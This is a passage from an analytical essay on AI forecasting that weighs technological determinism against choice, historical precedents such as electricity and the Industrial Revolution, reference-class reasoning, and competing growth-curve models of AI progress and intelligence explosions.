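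Dafoe also takes an example from Hughes about Britain, which long preferred small local power companies, partly because they suited its traditions of local government. Parliament created the national grid in 1926, but Dafoe dates the switch to the Second World War, when the costs had become excessive. The earlier date still fits an explanation based on economic pressure, but it makes war look less important.

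A deeper difficulty is that competition can influence societies without anyone losing a war or going bankrupt. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing planes, and Dafoe thinks societies similarly anticipate what would happen if they fell behind. He concedes that a critic could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. The records look very similar whether a government adopts a weapon because it would otherwise lose or because it wrongly believes it would.

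The transformational view often relies on a mechanism like Dafoe's. Vinge expected competition to overcome any reluctance to build superintelligence, and *AI 2027* has an ending called "race". How much choice competition leaves depends on how quickly those who hold back lose out. If an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, a country that paused alone would have very little choice. If AI takes decades to transform economies, the same country could wait, learn from other people's mistakes and catch up later. So Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can shape AI depends partly on their forecast of how fast it will change economies, and someone who rejects that forecast has reason to doubt some of the confidence.

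### "The future of AI is already written"

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the most determinist recent statement about AI. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water from reaching the valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil want to automate every job. They work at Mechanize, a start-up, and according to Fortune they came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI.

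Much of their case repeats Heilbroner's, with more examples and fewer reservations. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The civilisation Cortés met in Mexico had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, currency, bureaucrats and a monarch. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

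Barnett and colleagues then argue that any technology which offers quick and overwhelming advantages will arrive whatever people do. They count AI as such a technology because it can help with almost any task. They also think that AI which replaces workers will outcompete AI which assists them. For example, someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

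The most detailed reply is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, which counts against the view that useful technologies appear as soon as they can. He also notes that the determinist claim narrows partway through, from technology in general to only technology that gives a decisive advantage. Drago calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because determinists can always say that a technology people gave up must not have been decisive.

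That charge is fair if Barnett and colleagues judge the advantage afterwards. They could avoid it by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as they have done with AI. But their prediction has no deadline, so they could describe even a 50-year ban on full automation as a delay.

Their opponents may want only a delay. Amodei, for instance, wants a slowdown but doesn't ask anyone to give up AI permanently. Determinists also don't have to expect full automation soon. Erdil himself expects it later than many people who think the future is still open.

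Unlike Mechanize, Acemoglu and his fellow economist Simon Johnson argue that societies choose the direction of technology, including whether it replaces or assists workers. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they say this choice usually reflects the vision of whoever holds power. During the early decades of the Industrial Revolution in Britain, machines raised output considerably, but most workers' wages hardly rose and their hours got longer. Wages grew later, once new industries had created more work for people and workers could organise and vote. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to use taxes and subsidies to encourage AI that makes workers more useful.

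Their history is convincing about who gains from a technology, but it is less clear that it answers the example of the thousand robots. If AI alone eventually does a job better and more cheaply than a person with AI, a firm that keeps its staff will lose business to one that doesn't. A government can prevent this with a tax or a law, but its own firms may then lose out to foreign ones. Societies therefore have the choice Acemoglu and Johnson describe, but a country loses less by making it when more countries join in, and while AI still needs people's help. Drago makes the related argument that AI designed to assist workers should come first, while those workers still have money to spend on it.

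### Cases of holding back

People who think societies can refuse a technology often cite human cloning. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and no one is known to have produced one. Barnett and colleagues admit that this appears to be a genuine counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, and they are probably right. Cloning was also very unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts), so few people had much to lose from the bans. Researchers in Oregon did clone human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, which were useful. The case shows that a ban can last when there is little reason to break it, but not what would happen to a ban on something that governments and companies badly wanted.

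Nuclear power is a more informative case because countries with similar knowledge and wealth made different choices about it. France chose to get most of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. The United States built few new plants after the 1980s but kept its old ones running. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas could generate electricity for nearly the same price.

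Drago reasonably replies that people can create substitutes. Solar and wind power couldn't compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments subsidised them until they could. If he is right, societies can widen their own choices. Dafoe is more doubtful that they can do this often. Someone has to identify two technologies that could both succeed, when investors are already looking for the next one that will. Predicting which will have better effects is harder still. That prediction was unusually simple for solar panels because the harm from burning coal was already well known.

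**The machine gun** is a case of restraint that failed. European armies used it to terrible effect in colonial wars, but many of their officers did not expect it to matter much in a war between Europeans. The historian John Ellis, in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), attributes this largely to their faith in courage and the cavalry charge. British infantry battalions went to war in 1914 with two machine guns each, and by 1918 they had dozens. This is a clear example of Dafoe's mechanism, because attitudes that had lasted for decades collapsed within a few years once a European enemy tested them. But no government had tried to ban the gun and no treaty limited it, so the case is better evidence of how long an army can neglect a weapon than of whether rivals can agree to limit one.

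**Nuclear weapons** are a better test of agreement. Barnett and colleagues consider them the true measure of how little control people have, because nothing else can replace them and many countries built them anyway. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and some sixty years later only nine did. South Africa had built a small arsenal and dismantled it. Many other countries that could have built a bomb chose not to because of treaties, inspections and the protection of powerful allies. None of the great powers has given up its weapons, however. Restraint limited the spread of the technology only after several countries had developed it, so this history offers little reassurance to people who fear the *first* superintelligence.

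The history of encryption shows that control of a technology depends heavily on what inspectors can see. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, but people copied it across borders anyway. (Barnett and colleagues mention the prosecution of developers, but the best-known one, Phil Zimmermann, was investigated for three years and never charged.) Nuclear bombs are easier to control because they require uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and hide, while encryption software is just a file. AI is somewhere between them, because training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, but a finished model can be copied as easily as any other software. Limits on training may therefore be easier to enforce than limits on use.

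None of these cases combines everything that makes AI difficult, but they suggest that nations can hold back for a long time when a technology has a substitute, when it gives little advantage over rivals, or when they can check on each other. The more strongly someone believes in the transformational view, the less they can expect the first two conditions to hold for AI.

### Believing in the inevitable

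People's beliefs about whether a technology is coming can affect when it comes. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that physicists might soon be able to build extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, though Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build a bomb. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) presents this as the original example of a warning that sets off a race to build the technology people feared.

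The Americans' fear of their rival was mistaken, and it led to a bomb only because they were right about the physics. Believing that a technology is inevitable can bring it forward by years, perhaps many years, if it is feasible, but can't make an impossible technology work. The self-fulfilling belief that worries Fisher and Severini would therefore affect when AGI arrives much more than whether it is possible.

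Drago thinks Mechanize's founders undercut their claim that full automation is inevitable by ending their essay with an advertisement for software engineers. He asks why anyone would need to work for something that is bound to happen. This is less contradictory than it looks, because the founders believe automation will bring medical cures and abundance, and they say openly that the one real choice is whether to hasten it. But if they can hasten it, they can't use inevitability as an excuse. If their work brings full automation forward by five years, they share responsibility for what happens in those years.

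An inevitable outcome isn't necessarily a good one, either. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller calls himself a technodeterminist compared with most people, but he still criticizes the essay for offering only a paragraph and a half of possibilities, and no evidence, to support its claim that a highly automated world would be very good.

The belief that technology drives history may do most harm by discouraging people from cooperating. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. He writes that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but that the trend is in the right direction. This is more a hope than a forecast, and the companies' quarrel in September 2026 over slowing down gives it mixed support. An agreement to slow down works only if each party expects the others to keep it, so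 a company that becomes convinced its rivals will never stop has one more reason not to stop itself, even if it is wrong about them.

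## Which past transitions count as precedents for AI?

Forecasts of how fast AI will change the world depend heavily on which past cases people count as precedents, as do arguments about whether societies can refuse a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Others compare it to the Industrial Revolution, the invention of farming or even the arrival of human beings.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases against which someone judges a new one. Every new case belongs to many such sets, and the choice among them often changes the judgment. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes but also runs marathons will die within ten years. Death rates differ among men of 60, smokers and marathon runners. The insurer could narrow the class to people exactly like him, but then he would be the only member.

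Choosing which past transitions to compare AI with is an example of what philosophers call the *reference class problem*. They usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define an event's probability as how often it happens in some class of cases. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that rival theories have their own versions of the problem, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. So forecasters can't avoid it by calling a probability their personal opinion, at least if that opinion is supposed to guide anyone else.

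The choice of precedent can greatly change an estimate of AI's effects. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (August 2026) estimates AI's effect on emissions, which requires a figure for its effect on economic growth. Direct evidence was scarce, so the researchers used two scenarios that differ mainly because they rest on different historical precedents. In one, AI adds modestly to growth, as earlier information technology did. In the other, it starts a new industrial revolution. The researchers calculate that the last two industrial revolutions each roughly doubled the annual growth rate, from 0.54% to 1.20% and then to 2.50%.

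### Electricity

By 1990 companies had bought many computers with little visible effect on productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David explained why this might be normal. Light bulbs were on sale by about 1880, and London and New York had generating stations soon afterwards. But according to History News Network's summary of his paper, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. David calculated that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. Their share reached half about two decades later, and Devine (1983) puts it at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

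The delay had more to do with factory design than with the quality of the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to machines on several floors. Owners who switched to electricity at first replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes David's explanation for the wait: "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919, after three slow decades.

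If AI follows the pattern of factory electrification, its main economic effects are decades away, and workers may do fairly well. American factory wages rose sharply around the First World War, partly because immigration had fallen, and they stayed high while factories electrified.

Old factories slowed electrification because they still worked. The precedent therefore fits a hospital with an expensive records system better than it fits a company that starts from nothing, where the comparison is weakest. David noticed that fast-growing industries electrified early because they were building new plants anyway. The automated firms that Patel expects would also be building from scratch.

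### The Industrial Revolution

Both camps compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect superhuman AI to have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor, in the joint statement in Asterisk, suggest that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks just as the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones. The pace of the Industrial Revolution fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that British output per worker grew by 0.26% a year between 1760 and 1800, 0.63% until 1830 and 1.12% until 1860. Growth became about four times as fast, but this took several generations, and the final rate was still disappointing by modern standards.

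The Industrial Revolution is a more worrying precedent for workers. Allen found that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen attributes the gap to new machines, which made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and owners invested much of their profit in more machines. By the mid-19th century there was enough capital for wages to catch up, and between 1840 and 1900 they rose by 123%, faster than output per worker.

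Economists have since used this history as a warning about AI. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks they have the facts wrong. He kept Allen's data on money wages but used newer estimates of output and prices, and he changed how he adjusted wages for inflation. To find out how well workers lived, one compares their wages with the price of what they bought, such as food. To find out what share of the economy they received, one compares wages with the price of everything the country produced:

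labour's share of income = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Allen had to use the cost of living because there were no good annual figures for the price of output. The two price indexes diverged because cotton cloth was quickly getting cheaper. With the newer output prices, Crafts found that labour's share of income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen had found that it fell to 44.4%. The share going to profits still grew, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

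Crafts accepts that workers waited a long time for higher living standards, which rose by only about 12% in the 50 years to 1820. But output per worker rose by only 16%, and the population grew unusually fast. On his account, wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did, which makes the period a poor guide to a technology that raises productivity quickly. Even if Allen is right, the pause he describes ended because the new machines still needed people to work them, which might not be true of AI.

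### Foraging, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson looks for a pattern on a much longer timescale. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to estimates of the world's total output over two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the data well.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
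|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next mode did the same, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson gave an example in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He suggested that such a change was likely within a century, and that computers able to replace most human labour might cause it.

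His model also includes a number for how far each mode replaced the last. Farming mostly replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, and the change was sharp. The change from farming to industry was gradual because industry supplied farmers with better tools and better farming freed workers for industry. Which of these transitions AI resembles matters a great deal to workers, because people whose labour competes directly with AI might lose their livelihoods much as foragers did when farmers took over much of their land.

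The industrial row of the table fits recent data poorly. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. Hanson's curve allows a long, slow approach to that rate, but the world economy has grown by only 3% to 3.5% a year since 2000, doubling about every 20 years. Hanson took the doubling time in 2000 to be about 15 years, so growth has moved away from the predicted rate. He had also found that the dates were the least reliable part of the model. When he fitted it to data up to 1900, it placed the switch to industry in 2060.

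### Humans among the other large animals

Some people who fear superintelligence think the closest precedent is the evolution of humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but they survive only where people let them, because people are more intelligent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

Many large animals did worse than gorillas. After humans reached Australia and the Americas, each continent lost most of its large mammals, including the giant sloths and the mammoths. Scientists still argue about how much a changing climate contributed. New Zealand is a clearer case, because its climate was fairly stable when Polynesians settled there in the thirteenth century. The moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms, were extinct within about two hundred years. The settlers had no hostility toward moa, but they hunted them for food and burned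 the forest they lived in.

The analogy concerns what might happen after AI surpasses people, not when it will. Even there it has a large gap, because people have control over AI that moa never had over the settlers. People build AI systems, choose what to train them on, can test them before release and run the power stations they need. They can also pass laws. This is partly why the Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects to treating AI like a separate species.

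But building something doesn't guarantee control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* forecasters that nobody has solved the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. The extinctions are useful evidence that a more capable group can destroy a weaker one without meaning to, but very poor evidence of how likely AI is to do this to people, since the animals had almost none of the means of control that people have.

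Africa also complicates the comparison because it kept far more of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did. A common explanation is that African mammals evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. A gradual arrival may therefore be safer than a sudden one, though these animals had more than a million years to adjust.

### One question, many answers

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of precedent changes the estimated probability of a *break in growth* in the next ten years. A break in growth is a jump to a new mode, like the change from hunting to farming.

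The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a probability from a bare record of successes and failures. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far, and asked how confident they should be that it will rise tomorrow. His *rule of succession* is

chance of success next time = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 general-purpose technologies in history, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, but did not include AI. None of the 24 caused a break in growth within ten years of its arrival, so by Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that AI will is (0 + 1) ÷ (24 + 2), or about 4%. If slow breaks count too, four of the technologies could qualify: the domestication of plants and the domestication of animals, for farming, and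 the steam engine and the factory system, for industry. The chance then rises to 19%, but this is the chance of a break at some point, not within ten years.

Hanson's series has two breaks, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The estimated chance of another break depends on whether each decade or each doubling of the world economy counts as a trial. There have been about 200,000 decades since two million BC, but only about 27 doublings. Counting doublings gives a 10% chance of a break in each doubling, or about 5% per decade at the current rate of growth.

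| What counts as a trial | Breaks | Trials | Chance within a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology (long list) | 0 | 24 | 4% |
| A general-purpose technology (steam, electricity and computing only) | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| A decade since two million BC | 2 | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
| A doubling of world output | 2 | 27 | 5% |

Hanson also estimated when the next break would come if the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as an earlier one. A version of his model with four modes gives the dates 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The first date passed without a break. If the other three are equally likely, the chance of a break by 2036 is one in three, over 20,000 times the lowest figure in the table. His preferred version, with three modes, gives no dates in the coming decade.

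The 20% in the second row is particularly odd, because cutting the list from 24 failures to three makes a break look five times as likely. The estimate jumps because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance before any evidence. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, noticed the same problem when he used the rule to forecast AGI. The rule gave a 20% chance of success by 2036, even after 64 years of failed attempts.

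Davidson replaced the 50% with starting points drawn from four reference classes, including ambitious goals of scientific fields, technologies that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. The goals of scientific fields alone supported a chance of success in the first year from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 12% and 0.5%. His overall estimate was 8%, but he made it before ChatGPT and meant it as a starting point for people to adjust as they learned more.

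### Choosing between precedents

More cases should make an estimate more reliable, but only if the cases are comparable. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey use six criteria for a general-purpose technology, such as having many uses and no close substitutes. They acknowledge that other scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book that lists 24 such technologies, Mokyr (2006) asks why the list includes ships and printing presses but not the ball bearing or the lever.

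AI easily passes most tests for a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that it meets all the standard conditions, including continuous improvement. But we can infer very little about growth from this. Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic effects out of their definition, and they cite lasers as a general-purpose technology that caused no great disruption because it fitted into the existing economy. They also show that such technologies need not cause a slowdown and then a surge, so the long wait for gains from electricity isn't a general rule.

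Statistics can help to choose a reference class when there are many similar cases. A University of Kent blog describes a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng that courts should compare classes with a standard formula that rewards a good fit to the data and penalises complexity. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. On this view, the tools can help an insurer with thousands of customers, but can't settle which class AI belongs to, because whether AI will transform the world is a single case.

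The best remaining guide is the cause of the earlier change. David's study is valuable because he explains why electricity was slow, so people can check whether the same obstacle applies to AI in a given industry. Hanson explains his curves much less fully. He suggests that an economy may have to reach a certain size before it can grow faster, and that the industrial mode began as a fast-growing process inside the old economy, possibly science. In about 1750, the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years, while the economy took around a century to double. AI research could be the next such process. However, Hanson also says that fast-growing processes almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the wider economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

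The most dramatic precedents have the worst records. American censuses counted the motors in factories, but experts on Britain's Industrial Revolution can still disagree about whether labour's share rose or fell. Hanson had two population estimates, drawn largely from genetics, for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and he calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor" in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, someone who had built a formal model of long-run growth doubted that fancy mathematics adds much to verbal argument when the data are so bad.

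*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) proposes language as a better precedent because AI extends thought rather than muscle. This may be true, but the comparison is almost useless for forecasting, because nobody knows when people began to speak or how speech affected their productivity. When the paper discusses economics, it too compares AI to engines and electricity.

### How fast AI is spreading

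People can already compare AI with computers and the internet on one point, the speed of adoption. Generative AI reached about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The personal computer took three years to reach 20%, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, and the internet took two, according to eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Adoption Surpasses* (2024). When Bick, Blandin and Deming repeated the survey for *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), the figure for AI had risen to 54.6%. By May 2026 it had reached 62%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies*.

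These comparisons of adoption speed depend on the starting date chosen for each technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* counts from the first mass-market version, which for personal computers was the IBM PC of August 1981. An IBM PC cost well over a thousand dollars, whereas ChatGPT was free to anyone with a phone or a computer. AI spread quickly partly because PCs and the internet, the two technologies it is compared with, were already widespread. Its lead also came mainly from use at home, since people adopted it at work about as fast as they had the PC.

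Surveys of AI use at work have since diverged, with one showing a fall and others a rise towards 50%. Most users don't use AI heavily. The Stanford lab found that nearly 90% of users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day, so daily users would be about 15% of adults. This fits Vinsel's account of how people usually take up new tools.

If AI spreads through workplaces as the PC did, the productivity boom will be slow to arrive. American productivity growth picked up in about 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC came out, and the same delay after ChatGPT would put the AI boom in 2036. Brynjolfsson thinks AI was already raising productivity in 2025, which would mean its effect arrived several times faster than the PC's.

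## Growth curves: acceleration, steady growth or levelling off

Forecasters who can't agree on a precedent can extrapolate from AI's own progress instead, but very different curves fit the same early data.

In *exponential* growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. *Logistic* growth starts similarly but slows as it nears a ceiling, which gives a curve shaped like a stretched S. In *hyperbolic* growth, the percentage keeps rising, and mathematically the quantity becomes infinite on a specific date.

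A logistic curve is an exponential with a brake:

growth rate = unrestrained rate × (1 − amount so far ÷ ceiling)

While the amount is small, the part in brackets is close to 1 and barely slows growth. Suppose something starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Exponential | Logistic at the same moment | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 50 | 47.7 | 5% |
| 150 | 131 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
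| 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

When the exponential reaches 50, the quantity has doubled more than five times and the curves are still only 5% apart. Few measures of technology are accurate enough to detect that gap. The forecaster also doesn't know the ceiling, and if it were a million, the gap at 50 would be far too small to see.

### Kurzweil against Modis

Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis argued for years about whether technological growth as a whole will level off. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks that when one levels off another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He argues that each S-curve is steeper than the last, so together they form an exponential. Modis (2012) replied in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that a series of S-curves is itself a growth process, so it will eventually level off too. For example, chemists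 discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves form one large S-curve.

According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Fisher and Severini report Kurzweil's view that he and Modis disagreed only about how long the S-curves would take to level off. If so, they were arguing about how high the curves would rise, which early data can't show.

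Modis tried to get round this problem by arguing that a process which has completed less than 10% of its growth can't have a serious impact on society, so once people notice a technology it has limited room left to grow. In his examples, the ceiling was at most 14 times the level at which the impact became serious. The rule isn't true, because a technology's effects depend on how much of it there is, not on how close it is to its ceiling.

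In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil writes that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, a doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic plot but changed far more. The 10 million added nodes would have mattered just as much whether growth levelled off at 20 million or 20 billion.

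Modis once estimated that he had fitted more logistic curves than anyone in history, so his record is a fair test of the method. In 2005 he forecast that internet use in the United States would level off at about 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. He also expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, but more than two-thirds of the world's population is now online.

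He had allowed for a new S-curve after a decade or so of slow growth, but that is very close to Kurzweil's own theory. A ceiling is a weak forecast if the forecaster can add another S-curve whenever the data pass it.

Modis's forecast for computer chips was further off. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold after 2012, when Intel's newest had about 3 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion. Blackwell is a different kind of chip, made of two joined pieces of silicon, but that doesn't explain a gap this large.

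One of his fits, based on data up to 1988, projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, when others feared for the survival of the species. Deaths through the mid-1990s followed the curve closely, but effective drugs arrived at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much the match supports his projection.

His work on world population shows how much a forecast depends on the years of data the forecaster chooses. An S-curve fitted to data from 1900 to 2009 levels off at under 10 billion people. When he fitted one to data from the past 2,000 years instead, it levelled off at 1.75 trillion.

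Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Modis had collected 302 milestones, from the Big Bang to the sequencing of the human genome, and grouped them into 28. Kurzweil used this collection to argue that change was accelerating. When Modis extended an exponential curve through the data, it put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change around 2022. A logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later pointed out that the milestones forecast by the exponential had not appeared.

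Change did not become infinite in 2022. ChatGPT was released that year, but whether it counts as a milestone depends on who chooses the milestones. Modis himself raised a deeper concern, that recent events may seem to crowd together only because people remember them better. Someone had told him, for instance, to add Facebook to the list. He also suggested that the milestone due in 2033 could be a cluster of achievements that includes AI, which Kurzweil would probably accept.

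### S-curves in the AI data

The argument started again in 2026 over METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete. METR had found exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve fitted much better than the exponential. However, the S-curve had an extra parameter, and they measured its fit on the same data they had used to draw it. They made no firm forecast and said that data alone could not rule out either curve.

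A logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so this one allowed less than one more doubling after June 2025. The best models had passed that ceiling by early 2026.

Ge and his colleagues also proposed a theory, which is more promising than their curve. They suggested that a model's ability is its basic skill multiplied by its skill at step-by-step reasoning, and that each follows its own S-curve. They proved that when several evenly spaced S-curves are multiplied together, the result looks roughly exponential until the last one bends, and then it levels off. This resembles Kurzweil's cascade, except that it ends. In this theory, AI keeps improving for as long as researchers keep finding new factors to multiply by, and a graph of past progress can't show whether they will.

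### A model with three futures

A forecaster needs some idea of what produces growth curves to choose between them. Fisher and Severini describe technological progress as a race between *innovations* and *bottlenecks*, the obstacles to further innovation. If bottlenecks multiply faster, the world stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and growth keeps accelerating. They call this the Singularity world.

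A simple equation can imitate this race. Let A be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let it grow at a rate that depends on its own level:

growth rate of A = 0.1 × A^k

When k is zero, A^k is always 1 and technology grows at a steady 10% a year. Growth speeds up as technology improves if k is positive, and slows down if k is negative.

| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
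| k = 0.5 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 16 | Infinite |
| k = 0 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| k = −0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The three futures differ widely by year 20, but at year 5 the highest is only about 14% above the lowest. A small error in the starting rate would hide that difference, because exponential growth at 11.5% instead of 10% also reaches 1.78 in year 5.

This model only loosely matches Fisher and Severini's worlds. When k is negative, technology still grows for ever, but at a falling percentage rate, so it never quite stagnates. Making it level off requires adding a ceiling, as in the logistic curve. The steady world is also fragile in this model because it requires k to be exactly zero, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

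What k stands for comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Two forces work against each other in it. More research effort speeds up progress, though less than proportionally because researchers duplicate each other's work. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and

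k = strength of extra research effort − rate at which ideas get harder to find

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort makes research about 30 times as fast, which implies a strength of about 0.74 for the first force. Each doubling of AI researchers therefore makes research 1.67 times as fast. If ideas get harder at a rate of 0.24, each doubling of technology makes progress 15% slower for the same effort. Together, these effects make growth 41% faster after every doubling, as shown in the first row of the table. The same calculation with a rate of 1.24 gives the last row.

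When people do all the research and their number stays constant, the first force disappears and k must be negative. Societies have avoided a slowdown mostly by adding researchers. In this model, automating research matters because better technology would then add researchers by itself.

### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

The best-known evidence on the second force is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues measured research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research effort produces. They found it falling in fields as different as farming, cancer research and computer chips. Fisher and Severini cite the paper's overall finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and contrast it with the doubling they think transformationalists would expect.

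Transformationalists don't need research productivity to rise, though, as Bloom's own example of computer chips shows. By his team's count, it took 18 times as many researchers to keep chips improving at their usual pace in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell sharply. But chip density doubled every two years over those four decades, which means about four doublings of research effort produced about 20 doublings of density. If faster chips could have done the research themselves, each doubling of density would have supplied far more research effort than the next one required, and k would have been positive the whole time.

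The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined something like this in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. After four years the speed is infinite. (He ignored the growing difficulty of the research, and the time it takes to build a chip factory.)

The economy as a whole looks much less explosive. Research effort has grown considerably faster than productivity there, so k would be negative even if AI took over the research and nothing else changed.

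Economists had already tried to work out how AI would affect these models. In a 2021 report on explosive growth, Tom Davidson found it plausible that advanced AI could push the world economy to growth of 30% a year this century. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, reviewed the arguments and agreed that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but thought nobody should be highly confident of it. Both reports came out before AI was doing much AI research that could be studied.

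Newer work concentrates on AI software, where researchers can measure progress more directly. They compare how fast the software has improved with how fast research effort has grown:

returns to research = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

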